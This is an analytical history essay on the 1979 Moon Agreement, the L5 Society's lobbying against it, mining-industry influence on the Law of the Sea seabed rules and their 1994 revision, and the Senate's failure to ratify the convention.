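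Michaud dates the senators' letter to November 1979. Richard Darman, a former official who testified at the 1980 hearings, gave the date as October 30. If Darman was right, the letter went out three days before a General Assembly committee approved the agreement on November 2, and it didn't stop the American delegate from supporting the text. But the State Department then suspended action on signing, and the administration set up an interagency group to study the agreement.

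The society kept up the pressure while the group worked. In its April 1980 issue, the libertarian magazine Reason asked readers to write to President Carter, citing a State Department source who thought letters would be "very helpful". The same item, in *Editor's Notes* (1980), reports that Carolyn Henson put the chance of beating the treaty at 90 percent.

A subcommittee of the Senate's commerce committee, which oversees the space programme but has no power over treaties, held hearings on July 29 and 31, 1980. The subcommittee's chair, Adlai Stevenson of Illinois, wanted to know what the agreement meant. Owen could not tell him whether the administration would sign it, and didn't expect a decision until "sometime next year", after the November election.

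### Two readings of "common heritage"

Owen presented both sides because the administration had no position, but he was firm that the phrase "common heritage" contained no legal rules of its own. Article 11 says that the common heritage "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", and the Soviet Union had insisted on those words as a condition of accepting the phrase. Any meaning that "common heritage" acquired for the seabed would therefore not bind anyone on the Moon. The negotiators had rejected a proposal from some countries to ban mining until the regime was ready, and American delegates had stated repeatedly that mining could go ahead in the meantime.

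Galloway agreed and criticized the opponents more sharply. She told the senators that in several decades of research on public affairs, she had never met a subject with so much misinformation. Three presidents had approved the American position between 1972 and 1979, and she found it strange that opponents had waited eight years to object to it. Christol, a law professor at the University of Southern California, also said it was wrong to think that the agreement would keep private enterprise out of space or served a Soviet plot.

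The critics mostly didn't dispute the law. Ratiner argued that it was irrelevant because a future conference would be a political negotiation, and most governments would arrive with a settled idea of what the agreement's terms meant. They had spent 12 years working out those meanings in talks on the seabed. Both the Moon Agreement and the draft seabed treaty used the terms "rational management" and "equitable sharing." In the seabed treaty, he said, the first had turned into limits on production, and the second into international taxes and the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

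Marne Dubs, a vice president of the copper company Kennecott, spoke for the American Mining Congress. Dubs pointed out that when the United States accepted the phrase for the seabed in 1970, its negotiators had also promised that only a later treaty would define it. Dubs thought the space negotiators were repeating the mistake and seemed never to have heard of the Law of the Sea.

Darman, who had been vice chairman of the American delegation to the seabed talks in 1977, made the argument most carefully. He accepted that the agreement didn't require a seabed-style regime, but he thought one very likely because the same governments would be negotiating and anyone who wanted different rules for the Moon would have to explain why the rules for the ocean floor shouldn't apply there too.

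The critics also claimed that the agreement would stop mining without banning it. Talks on the regime would begin only when mining was nearly feasible, but companies wouldn't spend large sums on the research needed to make it feasible until they knew the rules. Dubs said the second treaty might therefore never be negotiated. Owen replied that companies faced an uncertain legal future whether or not the United States joined, and that the agreement at least confirmed their right to own what they extracted, a right some countries denied under the 1967 treaty.

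Much depended on which precedent the conference would follow. Galloway preferred Inmarsat, an international organisation for maritime satellites in which each member contributes capital and receives a proportional return. Owen mentioned Intelsat, a similar organisation for telecommunications. Ratiner answered that satellites had never competed with anything developing countries sold, whereas minerals from space might. But according to Owen, NASA's experts didn't expect lunar minerals to compete with minerals on Earth. Lunar minerals were valuable because they would save the cost of launching building materials, so the countries whose exports had shaped the seabed rules would have less to fear.

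I find neither prediction fully convincing, but the critics were too sure of theirs.

The critics treated the 1980 seabed draft as the settled view of most of the world, but governments rewrote those rules in 1994, just before the period in which Owen expected the Moon conference to meet. The critics could fairly answer that the rules changed only because the United States had refused to accept them.

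Ratiner, the society's lobbyist, proposed going back to the UN to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the agreement, that defined "common heritage" as free access on a first-come, first-served basis. A better text might have satisfied some of the other doubters, but when Stevenson asked whether he really expected other countries to accept the protocol, Ratiner said they wouldn't in the foreseeable future. He said that if the attempt failed, the Senate would be glad it had not approved the agreement, and that the best result for business would be to "kill this treaty dead".

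### How much credit the society deserves

The order of events supports the view that the society stopped the agreement. American delegates supported the agreement in July 1979, and at the start of 1980 Reason's *Space Piracy* (1980) still described Carter as likely to sign. When Stevenson asked whether the State Department had a position, Owen replied that the agencies were studying recent criticism "to see whether this criticism will alter the original feeling about the treaty". By this official's account, the government began in favour and paused to reconsider because of its critics. That counts against the idea that the administration was hostile all along and used the society as cover.

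The society was also early to oppose the agreement. In January 1980 Reason described it as having "taken the lead", while the Aerospace Industries Association, which represented the big spacecraft manufacturers, was only expected to follow. Time's *Lunar Dustup* also described the society as leading the critics. The association's statement in the U.S. Senate record dates from August 1980, and a letter against signing from United Technologies, a large aerospace company, dates from June. By then the State Department had been holding back for more than half a year.

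The aerospace companies were not united either. Business opposition made a headline that May in Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980). But when the State Department asked major aerospace and mining companies and their trade groups for their views, only about half thought the agreement would inhibit private enterprise. The other half would accept it if the United States attached clarifications drafted by the American Bar Association's international lawyers. This split makes industry opposition a poor explanation for the administration's change of mind.

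The campaign faced little resistance. Michaud found hardly any support for the agreement, and none that was organised, outside the lawyers who had negotiated it and some academics. The government was not very enthusiastic either. Owen said the United States had never seen an urgent need for the agreement in seven years of talks, and Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, described his own attitude as "massive indifference".

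The society's own claims deserve less weight. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) told members that, as anyone in Washington would confirm, they "get all the credit" for the administration's hesitation. The members were paying Ratiner, whose law office supplied that report. The society had also claimed an important part in saving a mission to Jupiter in 1977, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud interviewed thought its influence had been marginal at best.

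The main argument against crediting the society is Michaud's point that its allies in Congress were worried chiefly about seabed mining. Thomas Heppenheimer, an early L5 activist, said that the society "was the tail on a very large dog". The hearings support this view. Dubs told the senators that signing the Moon Agreement would seriously weaken the American position in the seabed talks, which had just resumed in Geneva. Mining companies thus had a reason to oppose the agreement that was unrelated to the Moon.

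The letter from Church and Javits seems to support the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears. Darman cited it as an example of concern that the seabed rules would set a precedent, but Ratiner, who had spent years on seabed mining, supplied a draft. The letter may therefore show what he thought would persuade the senators rather than what already worried them.

The society's influence is also hard to separate from that of its lobbyist, Ratiner. He might have attacked the agreement for some other client, but he told Michaud that the society made him more credible because he could say he represented citizens who cared about a principle rather than profits. At the hearings he stressed that the society had neither sought nor received corporate money "for this particular fight", and that he had no ocean mining clients at the time. Michaud records that earlier in 1980 Ratiner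 and the society's president, Gerald Driggers, had toured aerospace companies to raise funds, largely without success. They may have been raising money for other purposes, but the society was less detached from industry than the senators might have assumed.

In a second campaign the same year, the society had no powerful ally and failed. Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for studies of satellites that would collect solar power and beam it to Earth. The society set up a network of 500 to 700 volunteers to telephone other supporters, and Ratiner again visited congressional offices with a team of members. They won over two committees but then lost in a House appropriations subcommittee. The lobbyist was the same and the members were at least as active, but this time they were asking for money rather than opposing a treaty.

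The two-thirds rule mattered even though the Senate never voted. Church and Javits, who led the committee that would have received the agreement, warned the administration in a letter that signing it might not lead to ratification. Ratiner made the same argument in 1980, when he told the subcommittee that the Senate probably wouldn't approve the text as it stood.

Many other countries also stayed out of the agreement, which is a reason not to give the society too much credit. The Soviet Union, which had resisted the central principle for years, never signed, and neither did China, Japan, Britain or West Germany. France signed in 1980 and India in 1982, but neither has ratified. The decisions of American allies are weaker evidence. Ratiner predicted that Japan and most of Western Europe would wait to see what the United States did, and if he was right, the campaign may have influenced them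 indirectly. But countries could join without the United States, as Austria, the Netherlands and Australia did in the 1980s.

If the society had never called Ratiner, Carter might well have signed the agreement in early 1980, but the Senate would still have had to approve it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had just led Carter to ask the Senate to delay a nuclear arms treaty with Moscow, and some critics were already calling the Moon Agreement Soviet-inspired. The mining companies would have noticed the agreement eventually. In November 1980 Ronald Reagan won the presidency and the Republicans won the Senate. Reagan's first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had signed United Technologies' letter against the agreement when he was the company's president, and Darman went to work in the White House.

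That administration was very unlikely to send the agreement to the Senate, and the agreement was very unlikely to get 67 votes there. If Carter had signed it, the United States would most likely be where France and India are today, having signed but not ratified. The society probably changed what happened in the winter of 1979–80, and it spared later opponents from having to deal with a signed treaty, but it probably didn't change whether the United States became a party.

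### Space mining without the agreement

The agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force in July 1984. Ten years later the General Assembly considered whether to revise it and decided to take no action. Membership has barely changed since 2017, when there were 17 parties. Armenia joined in 2018. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and a year later became the first country to leave. That brought the total back to 17, the number HackerNoon's *Who Owns the Moon* reported for mid-2024.

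The United States has meanwhile written its own rules. A law that President Obama signed in November 2015 entitles American citizens to possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies. It also disclaims American sovereignty over those bodies. In April 2020 President Trump issued an executive order declaring that the United States doesn't regard space as a global commons. He rejected the Moon Agreement as neither effective nor necessary, and directed the secretary of state to object to any attempt to treat it as customary international law, which can bind countries without their signature.

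Some space activists credit their campaign with securing this freedom. Gayle Pergamit said in 1984 that the defeat of the agreement had preserved the right of private organisations to act in space. Yet the 2015 law is close to the position Owen defended in 1980, that nobody could own the Moon, that miners would own what they extracted, and that American companies need not wait for an international regime. The campaign's supporters and the State Department disagreed less about what American companies should be allowed to do than about whether a treaty would protect their right to do it. Joining the agreement would still have committed the United States to negotiate over sharing the benefits once mining was close.

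The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration that the United States launched with seven other countries in October 2020, are the closest international equivalent to the American position. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and they agree to share information about their activities and set up safety zones to avoid interfering with one another. The Accords contain no common heritage principle and no promise of a mining authority. They are political commitments rather than a treaty, so they did not need a Senate vote.

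By July 2025, 56 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, more than three times as many as belong to the Moon Agreement. China and Russia have joined neither. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords about six months before it announced that it was leaving the agreement, but Australia, the Netherlands and Mexico belong to both. They have not yet had to settle whether the two are compatible, because no company is mining the Moon and nobody has called the conference that Article 11 provides for.

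## Did mining companies change the seabed rules of the Law of the Sea?

In 1994 governments gave up almost every seabed mining rule that the small American seabed mining industry had opposed. They did so mainly because nobody expected to mine the seabed soon and the treaty was about to take effect without most industrial countries. Washington had demanded much the same changes in 1982 and got few of them, although the companies then had higher hopes of mining soon. The companies were largely responsible for the list of objections, but the Reagan administration had its own reasons for acting on it.

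### What the companies hoped to mine

The companies wanted manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore on the ocean floor, mostly under three to five miles of water. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* (1982) that the nodules are about 24 percent manganese and 1 percent nickel, with less copper and cobalt. One mine might collect three million tons of nodules a year. GAO's *Uncertainties Surround Future Of U.S. Ocean Mining* (1983) estimates the yield at as much as 750,000 tons of manganese, but only 42,000 tons of nickel, 37,000 of copper and 4,000 of cobalt.

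The industry's best argument in Washington was that the United States depended on imports. The country imported about 98 percent of its cobalt, mainly from Zaire, and 97 percent of its manganese, mainly from Gabon and South Africa. Steelmakers needed manganese, and jet engine makers needed cobalt. But the companies' own plans didn't fit this argument well. Nickel was the metal most likely to make a mine profitable, and most imported nickel came from Canada. Three of the four main consortia didn't plan to recover the manganese.

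Those four consortia all had American members. U.S. Steel and Sun belonged to Ocean Mining Associates, Lockheed and Standard Oil of Indiana to the Ocean Minerals Company, and SEDCO to Ocean Management Incorporated. The copper company Kennecott ran the fourth. France and Japan each had a national group as well. British Petroleum had recently gained control of Kennecott, and foreign companies held between 25 and 75 percent of each of the other three consortia. The percentages come from Northcutt Ely, a lawyer who testified to Congress in June 1982 at the request of an ocean industry association. His testimony is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Law of the Sea (07/18/1982-08/12/1982)* (1982), a White House file.

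The consortia had together spent hundreds of millions of dollars on exploration and trial equipment. One of them told GAO that it had spent $120 million and would need another $250 to $300 million to perfect its technology, then $1 to $1.5 billion to build a commercial operation. By early 1982 the consortia had cut their budgets by about 75 percent. They blamed the draft treaty, though GAO also mentioned poor metal prices and high interest rates.

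The companies had a weaker interest in defeating the treaty than the advocates of space settlement had in defeating the Moon Agreement. The United States held that anyone could already collect nodules as a freedom of the high seas, but only an international agreement could give one company an exclusive right to a site. Bankers told GAO that they wouldn't finance mining without a satisfactory treaty, and that the 1981 draft wasn't satisfactory. The companies needed governments to change Part XI, because they would still lack secure title to a mine if the United States stayed out of the treaty.

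### The rules they opposed

Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. Under a compromise known as the parallel system, the Enterprise would mine some sites while private and state companies mined others. A company applying for a contract had to offer an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries, so companies would have to find ore for their competitors. Industrial countries also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, which would have cost the United States at least $300 million.

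The Enterprise could also require a contractor to sell it mining equipment and know-how on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions" if it couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market. Developing countries had a similar right. The companies expected to lose trade secrets and get a poor price. GAO thought the danger was smaller than they claimed, because the duty would expire after ten years and a government study had found 34 companies able to supply mining systems. If the study was right, the Enterprise would seldom have needed to use this power.

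The production limits were a more serious problem. For 20 years, seabed nickel output couldn't exceed the growth in world nickel consumption during the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If consumption grew by 100,000 tons in those five years and by another 50,000 tons afterward, the limit would be 100,000 plus 30,000, or 130,000 tons, enough for three mines producing 42,000 tons each. The Enterprise was entitled to one of them. GAO expected the formula to allow three or four mines at first and at most 15 over the 20 years, while five Western consortia would probably want at least two each.

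The stated purpose of the limits was to protect developing countries that exported the same metals. But only about a third of the world's nickel came from developing countries, so Canada and Australia stood to gain most. GAO agreed with the companies that the limits would discourage investment and suggested compensating poor exporters in other ways.

The voting rules worried officials at least as much as they worried the companies. Each state would have one vote in the Authority's Assembly, which would set general policy, while a 36-member Council would make the decisions that directly affected miners. The text guaranteed three Council seats to the socialist states of Eastern Europe and none to the United States by name. Negotiators later added a seat for the largest consumer of the seabed metals, which the treaty's supporters took to mean the United States, but Ely objected that the Soviet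 Union used more manganese.

Finally, a conference would review the whole system 15 years after mining began. Its amendments would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them, even if the US Senate had refused its consent. The amendments wouldn't affect existing contracts, but the companies didn't expect a decent return until their second or third mines, so they wanted to know the later rules before paying for the first.

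The United States had itself suggested two of the provisions the companies most disliked. In 1976 it proposed temporary production limits to win over countries that mined the same metals on land. That year Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also offered help with technology so that developing countries would accept private mining.

### From the 1980 Act to the vote of April 1982

Members of Congress introduced seabed mining bills in every Congress from 1971 to 1980, and more than a dozen committees and subcommittees held hearings. In June 1980 President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. According to Ely, the House had passed it by 312 to 80 and the Senate by acclamation.

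The Act let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issue American companies licenses to explore the seabed and, later, permits to mine it. The United States claimed no sovereignty over the ocean floor under the Act, and commercial mining could not begin before 1988. The president could make agreements with countries that had similar laws, so that each country would respect the others' claims. The Act was meant to last only until the United States joined an acceptable treaty, which had to give Americans "assured and nondiscriminatory access" to the minerals.

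Neither the mining consortia nor Carter's chief negotiator, Elliot Richardson, expected the Act to produce a mine, although it followed nearly ten years of hearings and the lopsided vote suggests that the industry had persuaded Congress. Richardson later explained that he had supported the bill as a bargaining chip and never believed anyone would invest any money under it. Consortium officials also told GAO that the Act would do little to encourage investment, since any treaty would override it.

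The conference expected to finish the treaty in 1981. That March, days before a session opened, the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole draft and removed the leaders of the American delegation. Republicans had complained in their 1980 platform that the negotiators showed too much concern for nations unable to mine the seabed.

In January 1982 the National Security Council (1982) circulated the review's results in a secret paper. The reviewers found the navigation rules acceptable and most other parts consistent with American interests, but the seabed rules, in their view, made the treaty "unratifiable". Nine departments and agencies, including State and Defense, wanted to return to the conference and negotiate, but the Interior Department did not support their approach.

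Four of the agencies' six top priorities matched the companies' complaints: the Authority's decision-making, production limits, technology transfer and the review conference. The other two were political and did not affect whether a mine could operate. The agencies wanted to keep national liberation movements from joining the treaty or receiving its revenue, and to minimise precedents for the New International Economic Order, the developing countries' programme of the 1970s. They gave lower priority to the financial burden on private operators.

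On January 29 Reagan announced that he would support ratification if the seabed rules met six objectives. They would have to:

- not deter the development of seabed minerals;
- assure access for present and future miners, and prevent the Enterprise from gaining a monopoly;
- give countries a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions;
- allow no amendment to take effect without the approval of the participating states, including the Senate's consent in the American case;
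- set no other undesirable precedents for international organisations;
- be likely to win the Senate's consent, which ruled out compulsory technology transfer and funding for liberation movements.

When the conference resumed in March, the American delegation first presented general principles and then more than 100 amendments, which delegates called the Green Book. The Group of 77, a bloc of over 110 developing countries, rejected both as a basis for negotiation, arguing that the amendments would alter the treaty's basic character. Eleven other countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, offered compromise texts with little success.

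The companies did win one large concession. The conference adopted a resolution that gave "pioneer investors", those already exploring the seabed, a protected claim to their sites once the treaty took effect. Ely thought this concession almost worthless. A pioneer still had to surrender a second site, explore it for the Enterprise at cost plus ten percent and accept the treaty's other rules. It would also lose its position if its government failed to ratify. He compared the privilege to "a priority in line for the guillotine". The Soviet Union, however, abstained on the grounds that the seabed terms favoured the United States.

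On April 30, 1982, the United States demanded a vote instead of letting the treaty pass by consensus. The conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and most of the Soviet bloc abstained. France and Japan, both potential mining countries, voted yes. Reagan announced on July 9 that the United States would not sign.

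### Who decided against the treaty?

Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who presided over the conference, blamed ideology for the U.S. vote against the treaty. In Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982), he divided Reagan's officials into pragmatic and ideological conservatives and concluded that the ideological ones had won. Koh had spent years on the text and had little reason to blame its defects, but he was right that the mining companies weren't united behind the vote.

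The president of Ocean Mining Associates told Multinational Monitor that it would have been disastrous to let the treaty pass by consensus. An anonymous senior official at another consortium thought the pioneer resolution "does the job" and that the United States should sign despite the treaty's defects. The official doubted that a board would approve such an expensive project without secure international title.

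A private letter in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Law of the Sea (April 1982-05/20/1982)* (1982) supports the report of a split. On April 15, two weeks before the vote, F. Taylor Ostrander of the metals company AMAX wrote that some consortium members still considered the treaty bad overall, while others were delighted at the prospect of pioneer status. He added that it was the wrong moment to launch the "Committee of 100", a planned industry campaign in support of Reagan's policy.

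In September 1983 GAO reported that American ocean mining interests were "nearly unanimous" in rejecting the treaty. Its auditors had interviewed people from only three companies, Kennecott, Lockheed and SEDCO, and from the American Mining Congress, a trade association, and these people were commenting on a decision Reagan had already made. The National Security Council had recorded that the consortia held "differing views" on whether they could mine under various arrangements outside the treaty. The two findings are compatible because most companies disliked Part XI but disagreed about whether a bad treaty was better than none.

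The mining industry had access to the Reagan administration. Robert Keating, who had consulted for American companies on mining projects, raised money for Reagan's campaign and wrote the campaign's basic assessment of the treaty. He then joined the interagency group and the conference delegation while advising the Defense Department without pay. In December 1981, before Reagan set his six objectives, a dozen or more leaders of resource companies met James Malone, his envoy to the conference. Keating also organised chief executives to support the objectives.

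In May 1982, a sympathiser wrote to the White House giving Keating and Doug Bandow, a young presidential aide, much of the credit for the "no" vote. The letter is better evidence than a public boast, but its writer wanted the White House to keep using Keating's advice. Keating, who had supplied a résumé for a possible ambassadorship, also had reason to advertise his services. Bandow's objections were mainly philosophical. In an article that April he argued, following John Locke, that unowned resources should belong to those who find and work them, and he denied that the companies' welfare was the only reason to oppose the treaty.

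Other people in industry thought they had too little influence. Michael Uhlmann, a White House aide, passed on a complaint that Burundi in effect had more say over American policy than American industry did, because the State Department's regional bureaus dominated the interagency group. The complaint was hardly fair, given Keating's position, but it would be an odd one to make if the companies were dictating policy.

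After July 1982 the administration did less to build a mining industry than one would expect if the industry had been its main concern. It planned to persuade Britain, West Germany and other allies to join a separate seabed agreement. Ostrander had addressed the letter about the Committee of 100 to George Shultz, then president of the engineering company Bechtel. By August Shultz was secretary of state, and he advised Reagan not to approach the allied leaders personally yet, partly to save his influence for other issues. An industry spokesman later told GAO that American ocean mining policy was a disgrace, and that the review had concentrated on the treaty's precedents and never covered what it would take to make mining feasible.

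Even the government's experts disagreed about whether rejecting the treaty would help miners. Leigh Ratiner, the L5 Society's former lobbyist, had become deputy chairman of Reagan's delegation. He told a House committee that an American permit issued outside the treaty was "a worthless piece of paper" that no commercial bank would lend on. Theodore Kronmiller of the State Department replied that three of the four consortia believed they could operate under American law. The consortia had not yet needed to raise the billion dollars.

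The Reagan administration drew much of its case against the treaty from the mining companies' complaints, but the 1980 election probably had more effect on the U.S. vote against it. The same companies had lobbied Carter's government, which was close to accepting the draft when it left office. If Carter had won a second term, the United States would probably have sought better terms for investors and voted for the treaty. The Senate might still have refused its consent, because the rules on amendments would have troubled even senators with no interest in seabed mining.

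### What changed in 1994

In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement on how to implement Part XI. The 1994 Agreement prevails where the two conflict. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, compared it point by point with the American objections of 1982. Oxman favoured ratification and so had a reason to present the objections as settled, but most of the changes are clear from the texts.

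| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Sets general policy, with one vote for each state. | Shares policy-making with the Council, and can only approve or return the Council's recommendations on matters the Council also handles. |
| American seat on the Council | No seat guaranteed by name. | A seat for the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. |
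| Council votes | Consensus on some questions, two thirds or three quarters on others. | Two thirds on most other questions, but a majority of any one group of states with a special interest can block a decision. |
| Production limits | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption. | No ceiling. Trade rules against subsidies apply instead. |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it on request if the open market cannot supply it. | No compulsory sale, only a general duty on governments to cooperate. |
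| Access to sites | The Authority may choose among qualified applicants. | First come, first served for applicants who meet set conditions. |
| The Enterprise | States must finance its first mine, and it enjoys several privileges. | No state has to finance it. It starts with joint ventures and has the same obligations as other miners. |
| Fees | $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year. | $250,000 to apply for exploration or mining, with other charges left for later. |
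| Review conference | Amendments can bind states that reject them. | The review provisions no longer apply, and the seabed rules cannot change without American consent. |

The interest groups on the Council are called chambers. Large industrial states are likely to control two of them, which have four members each, so any three of those states can block most decisions. An application also takes effect automatically unless the Council rejects it within the deadline, normally 60 days. Rejection requires the same majorities, so three industrial states can protect a miner's application as well as block a rule that would hurt miners.

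But the Agreement did not abolish the system. The seabed remained the common heritage of mankind, the Authority still issued the contracts, and a miner still had to give up a second site. The Enterprise continued to exist, though only formally. Even the Reagan administration had said it wasn't trying to change the treaty's basic structure. The rules on sharing surplus revenue still allowed payments to peoples without full independence, but any payment now needed consensus in both the Council and a finance committee on which the United States had a seat.

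A clause on past investment most clearly reflects the companies' own interests. Under it, American consortia that had spent enough under the 1980 Act would count as financially and technically qualified, on terms "no less favourable" than those of pioneers from other countries. Russia abstained from the vote because it thought the provisions for pioneers favoured the United States. Most of the other changes served both American companies and the American government, so it is impossible to tell from the text whether the companies or the government was responsible for them.

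### Why other governments agreed

In 1982 the companies were still testing equipment and pressing for better terms, and an American president had promised to support ratification if he got them. The other governments conceded the pioneer resolution and some smaller points but kept the system. By 1994 they had accepted nearly everything on a similar list of demands, although commercial mining was further away than ever. This order of events makes a rise in lobbying a poor explanation for the change.

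According to a companion essay to Oxman's, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar gave three reasons for reopening the question in July 1990: companies no longer expected to mine commercially before the twenty-first century, governments had become friendlier to markets, and the Cold War was ending. Over the next four years negotiators held 15 meetings, beginning with a small group of especially interested states. They identified nine issues that concerned the developed countries and settled six of them in some detail. For the other three, they agreed only on general principles, to be applied when mining became imminent.

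Changing economic beliefs best explain the direction of the rewrite. The Agreement's preamble refers to "a growing reliance on market principles", and its text replaces a production ceiling with trade rules and a protected state enterprise with ordinary commercial terms. In 1982 many governments still regarded planning and compulsory transfers as a fair way to divide a common resource. By 1990 communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and many developing countries were opening their economies, so their delegates could accept market rules without abandoning a principle they applied at home.

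Developing countries lost little by making the concessions because demand for the metals was weak, and nobody expected the revenue they gave up to arrive for years. According to the National Security Council, metals markets did not justify commercial mining even in January 1982. A year later the Interior Department said a draft of GAO's second report overemphasised the treaty, when the market offered little or no incentive to mine. If that was right, better treaty terms would not have produced a mine in the 1980s, and the companies' claim that Part XI was stopping them was at most partly true. But low prices can't explain which rules governments changed, and they might just as easily have led everyone to leave Part XI alone.

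The approaching deadline made leaving the seabed rules unchanged unattractive. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and most industrial countries had withheld theirs. In 1993 it became clear that the convention would reach 60 without them, which Oxman says gave the talks new urgency. It was due to take effect on November 16, 1994. Without an agreement, the countries that had ratified would have had to run the Authority with few of the states able to pay for it or mine under it. The industrial countries would have been left out while others set up the Authority and wrote its first rules under the unmodified text.

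That bargaining position depended on the industrial countries' long refusal to ratify, which the companies had helped to bring about. In the American case, their objections had gone into Reagan's list, which other governments then spent years trying to satisfy. So lobbying in the 1970s and early 1980s may have influenced the 1994 result even if the companies did little in the final talks. This is a more modest claim than that the companies rewrote Part XI, because the result also depended on Reagan's victory and the allies' hesitation. West Germany's economics ministry, for example, had opposed the mining rules as a new form of protectionism.

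### What developing countries gave up

Throughout the negotiations, the developing countries had wanted to take part in mining as well as receive a share of the proceeds. According to GAO in 1982, they sought guaranteed economic benefits, the technology to mine themselves, a strong voice in the Authority and protection for countries that exported the same metals. They suspected that companies would never sell them the technology voluntarily. They also regarded private mining alongside the Enterprise as a temporary concession, so they had insisted on a review conference with real power.

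By those standards they lost a great deal. They gave up the right to buy technology, the money for the Enterprise's first mine and the production ceiling. Governments no longer had to contribute to aid for countries whose exports suffered, so any such aid would have to come out of the Authority's own income. Without the review conference, private mining was no longer temporary. In 1982 Koh had already called the concessions to the United States "painful", even though they left the parallel system largely intact.

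Developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and a claim to a share of any surplus. Countries that export the metals found in seabed nodules, such as Chile, got their own chamber on the Council, which they can use to block decisions. The rest of the convention did not change, including the 200-mile economic zones that many coastal states valued more than nodules.

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Developing countries may not have thought the new terms fair, but none voted against them. The choice was between a weaker Part XI that the industrial countries might join and a stronger one that they would probably ignore. By October more than fifty states had signed the Agreement, including virtually all the industrial countries. The United States signed, but it could not join without the Senate's consent.

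## Why has the Senate not approved the Law of the Sea since 1994?

President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention and the 1994 Agreement to the Senate on October 7, 1994, and the Senate has never voted on them. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them twice by wide margins, but both times the majority leader kept them off the floor. By 2012, 34 senators had promised to oppose them, enough to defeat them. The opposition came mostly from small conservative groups that distrust international organisations, not from a mining lobby. These groups prevailed even though the Navy, the big oil companies and the only American company with active seabed mining claims had all asked for approval.

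### From one private objector to 34 senators

A month after Clinton submitted the treaty, Republicans won control of the Senate. Jesse Helms, who stalled several multilateral treaties, became chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1995. The committee's history of the treaty, in *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), lists no hearing before October 2003. Helms is the most likely reason for most of that gap, but he gave up the chair in 2001.

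George W. Bush's Republican administration made the next push for approval. Its officials had turned against the nuclear test ban and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and many of them expected to dislike this treaty too. After a year's review, they concluded that the 1994 Agreement had met Reagan's objections, and in February 2002 they told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that approval was urgent. John Bellinger, who had been a lawyer in Bush's White House, gave this account at hearings the committee published as *The Law of the Sea Convention* (2013).

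The committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to 0 on February 25, 2004. Its chair, the Republican Richard Lugar, later recalled that in more than four months of work it had received one negative message, from a private individual. But Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader, declined to bring the treaty to the floor, and it went back to the committee when that Congress ended. Lugar didn't say why Frist declined. Conservatives may have complained to Frist privately, or he may have thought the treaty wasn't worth the floor time in an election year. The unanimous committee vote suggests that the treaty could have passed in 2004, which was probably its best chance.

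By 2007 the opponents had organised. Bush urged the Senate in May to approve the treaty. The committee's report that year named about 30 companies and organisations that had written in support, including the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, AT&T and the World Wildlife Fund. It listed five groups that had written in opposition, among them the American Conservative Union and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Neither list included a seabed mining company.

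The committee voted 17 to 4 for the treaty on October 31, 2007. The four opponents, all Republicans, were Norm Coleman, Jim DeMint, Johnny Isakson and David Vitter. The Washington Times (2007) reported the next day that Republican leaders were trying to get 34 signatures on a letter, hoping that Bush and the Democrats would put off a floor vote. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, never scheduled one. The Republican leaders were resisting a president of their own party, so hostility to a Democratic White House can't explain the opposition at this stage.

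President Obama supported the treaty but did little for it at first. Lugar noted that in 2009 the administration listed it among 17 treaties without special emphasis. In May and June 2012 the committee's new chair, John Kerry, held four hearings. The secretaries of state and defense testified, as did six senior military commanders and the heads of the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers and Verizon. At the first hearing Kerry said he didn't intend to hold a vote before the November election, because he wanted to keep the treaty out of the campaign.

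The delay also gave opponents time to gather votes against the treaty. In Kyl, Inhofe and colleagues' *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate*, 31 Republicans, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, promised to vote no. On July 16 Isakson announced his opposition in a separate letter, and Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte announced theirs in a joint one, bringing the total to 34, enough to defeat the treaty. Kerry's spokeswoman told Weiss (2012), in *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*, that approval was still a matter of "when," not "if," but the Senate did not vote after the election either.

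### How much did the campaign matter in 2012?

Heritage Action (2012), the lobbying arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, said it had "led the conservative lobbying push" and described months of calls, emails and meeting requests from constituents. The Coalition to Preserve American Sovereignty (2012), represented by the former Pentagon official Frank Gaffney, also claimed part of the credit for the victory, though both groups had an obvious interest in claiming it.

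The evidence that opponents supplied the arguments is somewhat better. The legal blog Opinio Juris carried objections by Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation and the law professor Jeremy Rabkin the month before it published *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012). Portman and Ayotte's letter repeated most of those objections. But the 2012 post also noted that both senators were thought to be on Mitt Romney's list of possible running mates, which gave them a reason to please conservative voters regardless of what Groves wrote.

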